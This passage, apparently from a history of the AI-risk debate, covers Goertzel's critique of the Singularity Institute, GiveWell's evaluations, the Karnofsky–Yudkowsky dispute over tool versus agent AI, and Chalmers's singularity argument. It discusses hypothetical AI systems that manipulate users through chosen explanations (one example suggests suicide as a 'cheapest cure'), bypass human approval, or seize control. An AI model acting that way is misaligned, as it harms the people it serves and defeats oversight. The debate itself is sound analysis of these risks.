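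The former colleague was Ben Goertzel, who had held the title of Director of Research at the institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. When he blogged about OpenCog in 2010, commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, gave a name to the belief behind these comments. The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this. He therefore put one together himself. The full essay, which also ran on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies,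 or IEET, lists four premises:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a rough copy of them would soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself very quickly and people can't stop it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

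Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the premise about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed throughout history and survived. He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but only after an AGI had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end and expected to learn more from experiments on early systems. He doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about physics are right, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal.

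He mainly complained that the institute had shown that a disaster was possible and then talked as if it were likely. This was a reasonable thing to say to people who accused him of mass murder, but his own replies were no better supported. Human values have changed over the centuries, but people changed them, which tells us little about a machine that starts with a slightly wrong version. The random-mind premise also proves less than it seems to, because engineers don't draw minds at random. It works only if engineers who try to build a friendly mind will usually fail.

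Readers on Less Wrong discussed Goertzel's idea about intelligence and empathy. One argued that even a machine better than people at everything would gain by trading with them, because both sides end up with more when each does what it is relatively best at. Economists call this comparative advantage. Others answered that the theory covers only two options, trading with a partner or ignoring it. They said a superintelligence could also take the partner apart and use the material for something more productive, so it would trade only if it gained more from trading.

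Goertzel also said that most of the knowledgeable futurists who were very familiar with the institute's views, including Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not accept the Scary Idea. Their opinion deserves more weight than that of researchers who had never heard the argument. But both Bostrom and Goertzel considered AGI a potential threat to human existence. They disagreed with the institute about how likely the disaster was and what to do in the meantime. Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their behaviour, and develop a theory of machine ethics from the results.

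### GiveWell's first look

Donors had begun asking about the institute too. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show they did a lot of good per dollar. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the institute was a good place to donate.

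Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that competence hardly mattered. In the comments Nick Beckstead compared a donation to a vote. A voter in a swing state has perhaps one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks it foolish to vote. Suppose that a donor's efforts had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about seven billion people alive, the expected benefit would be

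7,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/10,000,000 = 7 lives.

Karnofsky would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He objected to what Yudkowsky had named Pascal's Mugging, in which someone tells a story with vast stakes and no evidence, and the listener pays because no probability seems small enough to justify refusing. He could not put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. The argument from high stakes therefore depended on the competence of the institute's staff, because it required an estimate of their chance of success. The institute's leaders also rejected the argument and said that the probability of a large effect was not tiny.

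In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. He was turning the Sequences into two books, while colleagues tried to get papers into academic journals and conferences. Karnofsky said he agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity. But he doubted the team, because the people who ought to know most about AI seemed to ignore the institute, and he saw little that impressed him, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. Its papers were in philosophy, and he questioned their relevance.

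The institute's representatives said they were trying to publish more, but were less sure about patents and products because anything useful for building AGI might hasten the disaster they wanted to prevent. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and prestige and give the staff a test that others would judge. He thought people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders could recognize, even if the mission didn't require such products.

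This was a sensible way for a novice to look for a track record, but it tested the wrong skill. A good speech recognizer would be evidence that the staff could engineer software, but little evidence that they had good judgment about superintelligence. The institute's reply raised another problem, because if it kept its best work secret for safety, donors could not tell whether that work existed. The representatives also blamed the shortage of results on frequent changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare but later decided that it was the wrong problem.

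### Tallinn's endorsement

The institute's representatives also named some supporters, most strikingly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He had spent several days around San Francisco Bay looking for somebody with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky and Tallinn talked by telephone that May (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, a friend of Karnofsky's who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call.

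Tallinn said he knew little of the institute's research output, and he thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem. He put the probability that an AGI disaster would kill everyone in double digits, and compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease who can't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, while Tallinn compared it to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, in which case their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

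Karnofsky then asked how he should judge the team, since he saw few technical credentials. Tallinn answered that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the team's members were very intelligent and understood the problem. Tallinn's opinion was better evidence than that of someone repeating what others said, because he had looked for counterarguments. But his search supported the claim that AI was dangerous, which Karnofsky mostly accepted already. It was much weaker evidence that the institute could do anything about the danger.

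### The "arrogance problem"

Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became its executive director in November. In January 2012 he asked the readers of Less Wrong what to do about its reputation for arrogance. Many replied that the boasting was a smaller problem than the lack of anything to back it up. One reader complained that the institute claimed to have enough decision theory for thirty or forty publishable papers but had published none of it. Another asked for more formal mathematical results. A former physics student said that a lack of modesty was the mark of a crank, and that Yudkowsky should write at least a couple of properly referenced and formatted papers a year.

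Muehlhauser defended his colleagues. He thought *Creating Friendly AI* had been far ahead of its time, and he mentioned Yudkowsky's very popular Harry Potter fan fiction. He suspected that a two-hour conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman would resolve most people's doubts. A reader explained that, to a stranger, the institute would seem to have an eleven-year-old document its author no longer stood by, some blog posts, a rewritten children's story and a clever employee. One commenter linked to an SL4 message from August 2006, the month Loosemore lost access to that list, and said that a few more minutes' thought might have spared the institute a persistent enemy.

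In the same month, Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about whether the institute had any special method to be proud of. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser described "Technical Rationality", which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with research on how human reasoning goes wrong. Goertzel answered that ordinary scientific reasoning had produced mathematics and technology, while this more formal kind had no track record. The proofs that probability theory is the right way to reason assume more computing power than any real mind has. Muehlhauser replied that science had succeeded because it came closer to ideal probabilistic reasoning than faith or tradition did. That may be true, but most of the people behind those successes never consciously used the method, and their achievements don't show that studying it improves anyone's judgment.

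Goertzel said in this exchange that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. Yudkowsky had dismissed an AGI researcher for being a creationist, and a reader could dismiss Goertzel in the same way. But the merit of Goertzel's computing-power objection doesn't depend on who made it.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Until then he had avoided arguing about AI itself because he thought others were better qualified. After many conversations with supporters and after reading most of the Sequences, he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing.

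One of Karnofsky's three objections to the institute's case was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one with an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anybody switched it on. The forum member Wei Dai had pointed out that cryptographers prove their schemes secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might specify their values correctly and find that the values themselves led to disaster, or the AGI might have a faulty picture of the world that showed up only after it had changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way.

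Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario was too specific, because it assumed a sudden jump to a general superintelligence. He thought specialized programs would more likely keep improving, and that people using them could study AGI so much better that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He added that programmers might never face a separate problem of friendliness, because in practice they call software intelligent when it does what they want. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

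### Tool AI

Karnofsky's remaining objection, which took up most of the debate, was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. He had developed the idea in emails to Tallinn after their telephone call. He asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions shouldn't just report them. The program he pictured had two lines, one that computed a prediction for a hypothetical action and one that printed it.

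Tallinn thought it over for a day and came back with three cases. If the program couldn't predict the effects of changing its own code, it wasn't powerful enough to worry about. If it could, and made the changes, the result would be the familiar intelligence explosion. If it could improve itself but didn't, he considered the situation unstable, because somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that acted on its answers. His example was a master program that repeatedly queried the predictor for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more afraid that a person would use it to take over the world, which research on friendliness would not do much to prevent.

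By 2012 he had developed this into a distinction between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route or ask for another, whereas an agent would drive the car itself.

| | Agent | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Find the action that scores highest on some measure, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Carry out the action | Show the action to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives |

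Karnofsky argued that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate calculating an answer from acting on it, so they could build an AGI that only displays its conclusions. Such a program would not be instructed to maximize anything in the world, so it would have no motive to deceive its user. People could examine its plans, reject the bad ones and learn from experiments. They could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make earlier theories of friendliness obsolete. Karnofsky concluded that the institute had assumed an AGI would be an agent and was therefore promoting the more dangerous design.

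He answered the usual replies in advance. If AGI had to come from self-improvement, he argued, programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. If a tool needed more data, it could report that, and people could decide whether to collect it. A reckless person who built an agent to gain power would ignore the institute's theories along with every other warning, so he thought the remedy was security.

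Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the tool AI proposal sounded safe only because it was stated in English. A real planner can't examine every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and its plan depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. His example of how hard planning can be was Rubik's Cube, where it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. No unaided brain could do that, so people did original research and wrote new software, and an AGI that beat them would have to do the same. The two-line program didn't specify how to do any of this work and just called it "prediction".

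Displaying the plan is also hard. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody may be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring explanations that people understand would mean that the program has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully answers that the patient will soon die of it, because it predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

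This is a strong reply to one step of Karnofsky's argument, the claim that a tool has no motive to manipulate anyone. That claim holds for a fixed display like a map, but fails once the program chooses among possible explanations according to what people will do after reading them. Yudkowsky had not shown that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, though, and neither man could say how much safer it would be. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what is gained when a person has to approve each plan, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

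Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about existing software. Karnofsky had said that practically all of it can run as a tool, but a computer reallocates its memory without asking the user, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Asking a person takes time, so programmers usually leave that step out if the program works well enough without it. Muehlhauser made the related point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that even if six competing teams were careful and built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

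### An attempt at a precise version

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to restate the proposal using AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not represent what Karnofsky wanted. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. In simplified form, it rates a policy by

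score = Σ weight(program) × reward signal that the program predicts.

Everything in this sum refers to AIXI's own inputs. One of the programs might model the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognize, and nothing in the formula identifies a patient, a city or a cure. AIXI can therefore pursue a particular pattern of inputs, but nobody knew how to make it pursue a particular state of the outside world. Yudkowsky called this an unsolved problem even in a toy universe such as the Game of Life.

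Asking the program about side effects would not solve the problem either. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, and a program can report the important ones only if it already has a model of what people care about.

Karnofsky agreed that these difficulties were real, but said programmers had overcome similar ones many times. Google Maps works from limited inputs and doesn't think as he does, he argued, yet it gives useful directions and lets him see why it chose them. Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison, pointing out that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms. He thought nobody could easily say why it recommended anything. He also complained that people who reason from analogies each choose a favourite and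 refuse to leave it, which he called "reference class tennis". A reader replied that declaring one's own subject unlike anything else is a way of winning the same game. Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software that programmers had needed to prove safe before running it, and someone suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

The exchange showed where the two men differed more clearly than the rest of the controversy did. Yudkowsky identified a mathematical gap that Karnofsky, who had no background in AI, had overlooked. Karnofsky was also right that AIXI was only an illustration, since nobody expected to build it. Whether real AI would be more like AIXI or more like Google Maps depended on future engineering, and a later part returns to that question.

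### What was left of the other objections

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could be 90% sure that a hundred experts would miss a fatal mistake. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that a careful group might work through all the difficulties. He said he did not expect a proof to guarantee safety, and that most of the work would lie in choosing the right thing to prove.

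Muehlhauser thought the objection about Friendly agents depended on the one about tools. The institute had always said that Friendly AI was very hard, and if there was no safer alternative, the difficulty was a reason to work harder. That seems right, except that Karnofsky was also pessimistic because he thought theory without experiments usually goes wrong. That reason applies to money spent on theory whether or not anyone ever builds a tool.

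Muehlhauser answered the charge that the scenario was too specific with a broader argument. He said that machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but that they won't necessarily do what people like. He argued that research can improve the odds, and that some of it takes so long that it should start early. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He also described a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for AGI exists long before the software. Once someone writes the program, the number of AGIs could go from one to ten billion as fast as computers can copy files. This was a better argument than the one Karnofsky had criticized, but the institute had not published it. Muehlhauser said that he and three colleagues had an outline but lacked the resources to write the paper.

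### Judging the organization

The second half of Karnofsky's critique concerned the institute's competence. He knew that some readers might find this part personal or mean-spirited, but said that an evaluator had to judge the people behind a charity that was attempting something no one had done before. The table lists his main charges and Muehlhauser's replies, and shows which charges depended on Karnofsky being right about AI.

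| Karnofsky's charge | Muehlhauser's reply | Did it depend on the argument about AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The institute had never clearly answered his three objections | Partly true, but there are hundreds of objections and little money | Largely |
| Few impressive people endorsed its specific views | True, but it had not tried hard to get endorsements | Partly, because the meaning of the silence was in doubt |
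| It avoided tests that outsiders could judge | Products would distract from the mission, though tests are useful where feasible | No |
| It believed in its own superior rationality without evidence | Staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated themselves | No |
| It spent its time on blogs and books, not on AI theory | It first had to build a movement that could supply money and mathematicians | Partly |
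| It lost $118,803 to theft, against a budget of $541,080 for the year | Two former employees took the money; courts had ordered repayment and controls were now better | No |

The charge of weak arguments relied on the assumption that any competent group would have dealt with the idea of tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that Good, Norvig, McCarthy and another of AI's founders, Marvin Minsky, had not thought of it as the obvious solution either. Hibbard, Goertzel and others had each scolded the institute for overlooking a different solution. This is a good defence against the charge of negligence, though it is slightly weakened by Yudkowsky's essay "Dreams of Friendliness", which Karnofsky had found. In it, Yudkowsky asked why an AI couldn't just answer questions, and argued that it would need goals to decide how to think. He had anticipated the question but answered it too briefly to persuade a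 reader like Karnofsky.

The dispute about rationality had little to do with AI. Karnofsky enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he said that writing good essays on basketball doesn't show that someone can play. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against defining a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", and argued that if the institute's staff had unusual insight, they should have had unusual success. Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars predicts it better. The reply is reasonable, but it also removes the most obvious evidence that anyone at the institute was unusually rational. Karnofsky also worried that a group convinced of its superior reasoning would tend to blame disagreement on flaws in its critics' thinking, and would have little reason to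 improve its arguments.

The simplest charge concerned a theft that came to 22% of the year's budget. Karnofsky dated it to 2009, though Muehlhauser at one point gave 2010. The theft was good evidence about the institute's bookkeeping and hiring, but it had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would share human values.

Karnofsky thought donors would help the cause more by withholding their money than by giving it to the institute. He offered to read a reply of up to 50,000 words if the director or a majority of the board endorsed it.

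### Reform and mathematics

Muehlhauser had already begun to reorganize the institute, and in a comment under the critique he listed the changes since September 2011: a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports, a list of open research problems, and three or four people checking the bank accounts. The institute expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. It had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading journal, which began the theory's long and mixed reception among academic philosophers.

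Yudkowsky said these improvements had needed money and would not have happened if donors had waited to see them first. Muehlhauser, his boss, publicly disagreed. Most of the changes cost very little, he wrote, and came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run an organization and had relied on others who, it turned out, couldn't either. A former intern with no management experience finally succeeded by reading what experts recommended and doing it.

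In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned mainly to mathematics, concentrating on what people later called agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should decide, learn and modify itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting that October at which Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned the new direction. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilization wasn't solving the problem, so MIRI should. Muehlhauser added that other organizations had taken over community building, that technical research attracted abler people than strategy did, and that it won more attention from universities. The last two reasons were partly about credibility, and they answered the complaints of 2011 and 2012 fairly directly.

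Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that designers had to build in safety from the very beginning. Amodei asked about a vision system that had learned from data in ways nobody fully understood. Would MIRI refuse to use it as a component of a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use it, so long as it only supplied information and did not choose actions or rewrite the system. He was much less willing to rely on testing. If someone draws a thousand good items from a well-mixed barrel, the next one is very likely to be good too. On a standard assumption, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that it is bad is

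1 / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.1%.

But a superintelligence would be in a situation that none of the tests had covered. Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would be too fragile to function at all, so ordinary engineering would remove some of the danger. By this time the critics were arguing with MIRI about technical assumptions, and hardly anyone mentioned academic degrees.

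In an online Q&A, MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research towards a more formal understanding of smarter-than-human AI and its safety requirements. The work had also begun to include machine learning. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, reported that MIRI had held one workshop on decision theory and another on machine learning problems such as how to limit an AI's side effects. Karnofsky was by then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI that year, it had outside technical reviewers read MIRI's papers. Specialists could now judge the work itself, whereas five years earlier Karnofsky had wanted publications mainly as a sign that the staff were capable.

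### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. A longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, describes his earlier reasoning. He had believed that any important subject has a community of credentialed experts. Since almost none of them endorsed the institute, he supposed that they knew of strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to explain them. Tool AI was his best guess at those counterarguments, and he was encouraged that friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive.

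His critique had therefore relied on credentials more than it appeared to. He presented tool AI as an argument that readers could judge for themselves, but he was confident in it partly because it seemed to explain why experts were silent.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to the institute in mind, and either weren't interested in its questions or were afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or tear it apart. Some took it seriously, many found its points new, and he thought the published criticisms were weak. None of the researchers he saw used anything like his distinction between tools and agents. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

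He had also learned more about machine learning. He now thought it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool in reinforcement learning. His proposal had required people to be able to see why a program reached its conclusions, and modern neural networks made that very hard. He still saw some promise in tools, but less than before. He also credited MIRI with becoming better run, though he ranked this below what he had learned about the experts.

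A calculation shows how much his conclusion depended on whether the experts had studied the argument. Suppose again that an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that an expert who studies it endorses it 80% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. This time the expert says nothing in its favour.

| Chance that the expert studied the argument | Chance of silence if it is sound | Chance of silence if it is unsound | Chance that it is sound, given silence |
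| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 96% | 99% | 49% |

In 2012 Karnofsky reasoned as if he were in the top row of the table, but by 2015 he believed he had been in the bottom row. The silence of many experts would be stronger evidence if each had decided independently whether to look at the subject, but it is much weaker if they all stayed away because the subject had a reputation for being silly.

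He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. Nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In future he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument, and quicker to investigate ideas that sounded strange. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and still sympathized a good deal with people who held his old views.

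## 2010 to 2020: philosophers enter, and their standing is questioned too

Philosophy was the first academic field to take up AI risk in print, several years before Karnofsky concluded that the relevant expertise belonged to no field. A few scientists, including Good and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, had written about an intelligence explosion earlier, but few colleagues followed them. The subject suited philosophers because their journals publish arguments about things nobody has observed, and they can earn credit for showing which premise an opponent must deny, without building anything. An AI researcher who raised the same questions in 2010 risked reminding people of the forecasts that preceded the AI winters.

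David Chalmers, a philosopher known for describing the "hard problem" of consciousness, had worked in an AI lab as a graduate student. He came across the word "singularity", a common name for the intelligence explosion, on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and wrote about it after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that people had mostly discussed the idea on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that its "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off, which he thought was a shame. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a far fuller discussion of how to give an AI good values. Other academics have since cited the article by Chalmers more than 400 times.

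### Three premises

By "AI" Chalmers meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" was more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" was as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers argued that human-level AI would arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and that each further advance, up to the superintelligence he called AI++, would come "soon after", meaning within decades. Each premise assumed that no disaster, shortage or deliberate choice would stop intelligent systems from building others. He thought human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Yudkowsky had been much bolder in 1996, when he predicted a singularity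 by 2021 in an article he later marked obsolete.

He gave two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, if blind evolution produced human intelligence, designers should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside whether such a system would be conscious.

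The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain simulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought that machine learning and artificial evolution probably were extendible, since programmers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

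For the last premise he recast Good's argument in terms of a sequence of machines, each designed by the one before and more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount. The argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Some critics doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* reports one speaker's suggestion that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. For such critics, Chalmers had a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion that needs only some ability G, such as programming, that improves the ability to build systems with more G. Other abilities people care about would grow too if they depend on G closely enough.

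### Would the gains keep coming?

Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most promising place to attack. Suppose that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. The 49th generation is then more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, since 1.1^49 ≈ 107. But suppose that the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and go on halving. However many generations follow, the total never exceeds

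1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... ≈ 1.21.

The same kind of process produces a superintelligence in one case and a machine about a fifth better in the other. Chalmers defended the thesis by arguing that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but was enough for Turing to invent a computer when the average person would invent nothing important.

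In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most technical objection. He pointed out that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. He also denied that any method can be extended forever. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), McDermott held that hardware breakthroughs arrive in unpredictable jumps and so do not guarantee steady improvement.

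McDermott made the objection about methods precise by using NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given mileage. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no program can find one quickly for every long list. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of cities. McDermott required each improved program to solve larger and larger problems of this kind quickly. If most computer scientists are right, no method can keep producing such programs. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items, because 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000.

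Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to vastly outperform humans, who can't solve large NP-complete problems quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply, and that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper after a miscommunication with the editors.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentaries, Chalmers (2012) said that McDermott had misread him. Chalmers had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which takes just one modest improvement. His definition also required every machine in the sequence to beat its designer by a fixed amount, which ruled out shrinking improvements. He was right about what he had written, but if the improvements do shrink, at some point nobody can build the next machine the definition requires, and the premise fails.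 Chalmers accepted that the question was open, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks had offered a parody that tests the same assumption. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, probably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers replied that designing AI might differ from teaching in this respect.

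In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gave the thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted. He granted that machines might approach human intelligence and questioned only whether they would then improve so fast for so long. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He also warned of bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program's work, the whole program will never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up that part. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more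 intelligent.

Thorstad had two good objections to the Turing example. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that gains will continue. It also concerns skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

Thorstad's evidence on computer chips is less one-sided. Researchers' productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet transistor counts kept doubling because companies spent far more on research. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra research themselves, so the outcome depends on whether their efforts grow faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad thought that even slowly diminishing returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine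 could become as far above people as people are above mice, but an AI might not need to be that intelligent to cause a catastrophe.

### Who replied, and on what authority

Chalmers described the leanings of nearly all the commentators in his reply. Sorting the 28 authors by their fields gives this count:

| Authors | Favourable or sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
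| 9 philosophers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 AI researchers | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 others | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The AI researchers were the most favourable group, which would surprise anyone who had heard that experts dismissed the idea. But they were not a random sample. Awret, the guest editor, had invited many of the commentaries, and people who think a question is silly tend to decline. The AI researchers also included Goertzel, Kurzweil and others who had already written in favour of the idea.

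Several participants appealed to their own field. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offered "reality checks" as a neuroscientist and doubted that the brain works by computation. Chalmers answered that his argument still works if one replaces "intelligence" with "understanding", the quality she thought machines would lack. However, she had more relevant training than he did for estimating how long it would take to simulate a brain. He allowed a century for individual cells, another for the brain's structure and another for the body and its surroundings, and admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was more deferential towards Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who claimed that his own designs were well on the way to self-improving intelligence. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to judge this fully, but advised caution about researchers who promote their own frameworks.

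Other people questioned whether Chalmers deserved a hearing. In a post that IEET carried, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote that Chalmers's problem, apart from his haircut, was that "he reads too much science fiction". Pigliucci, who was responding to a talk, said the argument started from the rapid growth of computing power, but in the published article Chalmers rejects that reasoning and says that software is the bottleneck. The Brains Blog accused Pigliucci of a very poor grasp of the argument. Chalmers received the same kind of ridicule as Yudkowsky despite being a philosophy professor, though his position did bring him defenders who had read the premises.

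The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, thought such scorn was superficial. He divided the idea into three steps and multiplied their probabilities:

P(singularity) = P(human-level AI) × P(rapid self-improvement, given that) × P(transformed world, given both).

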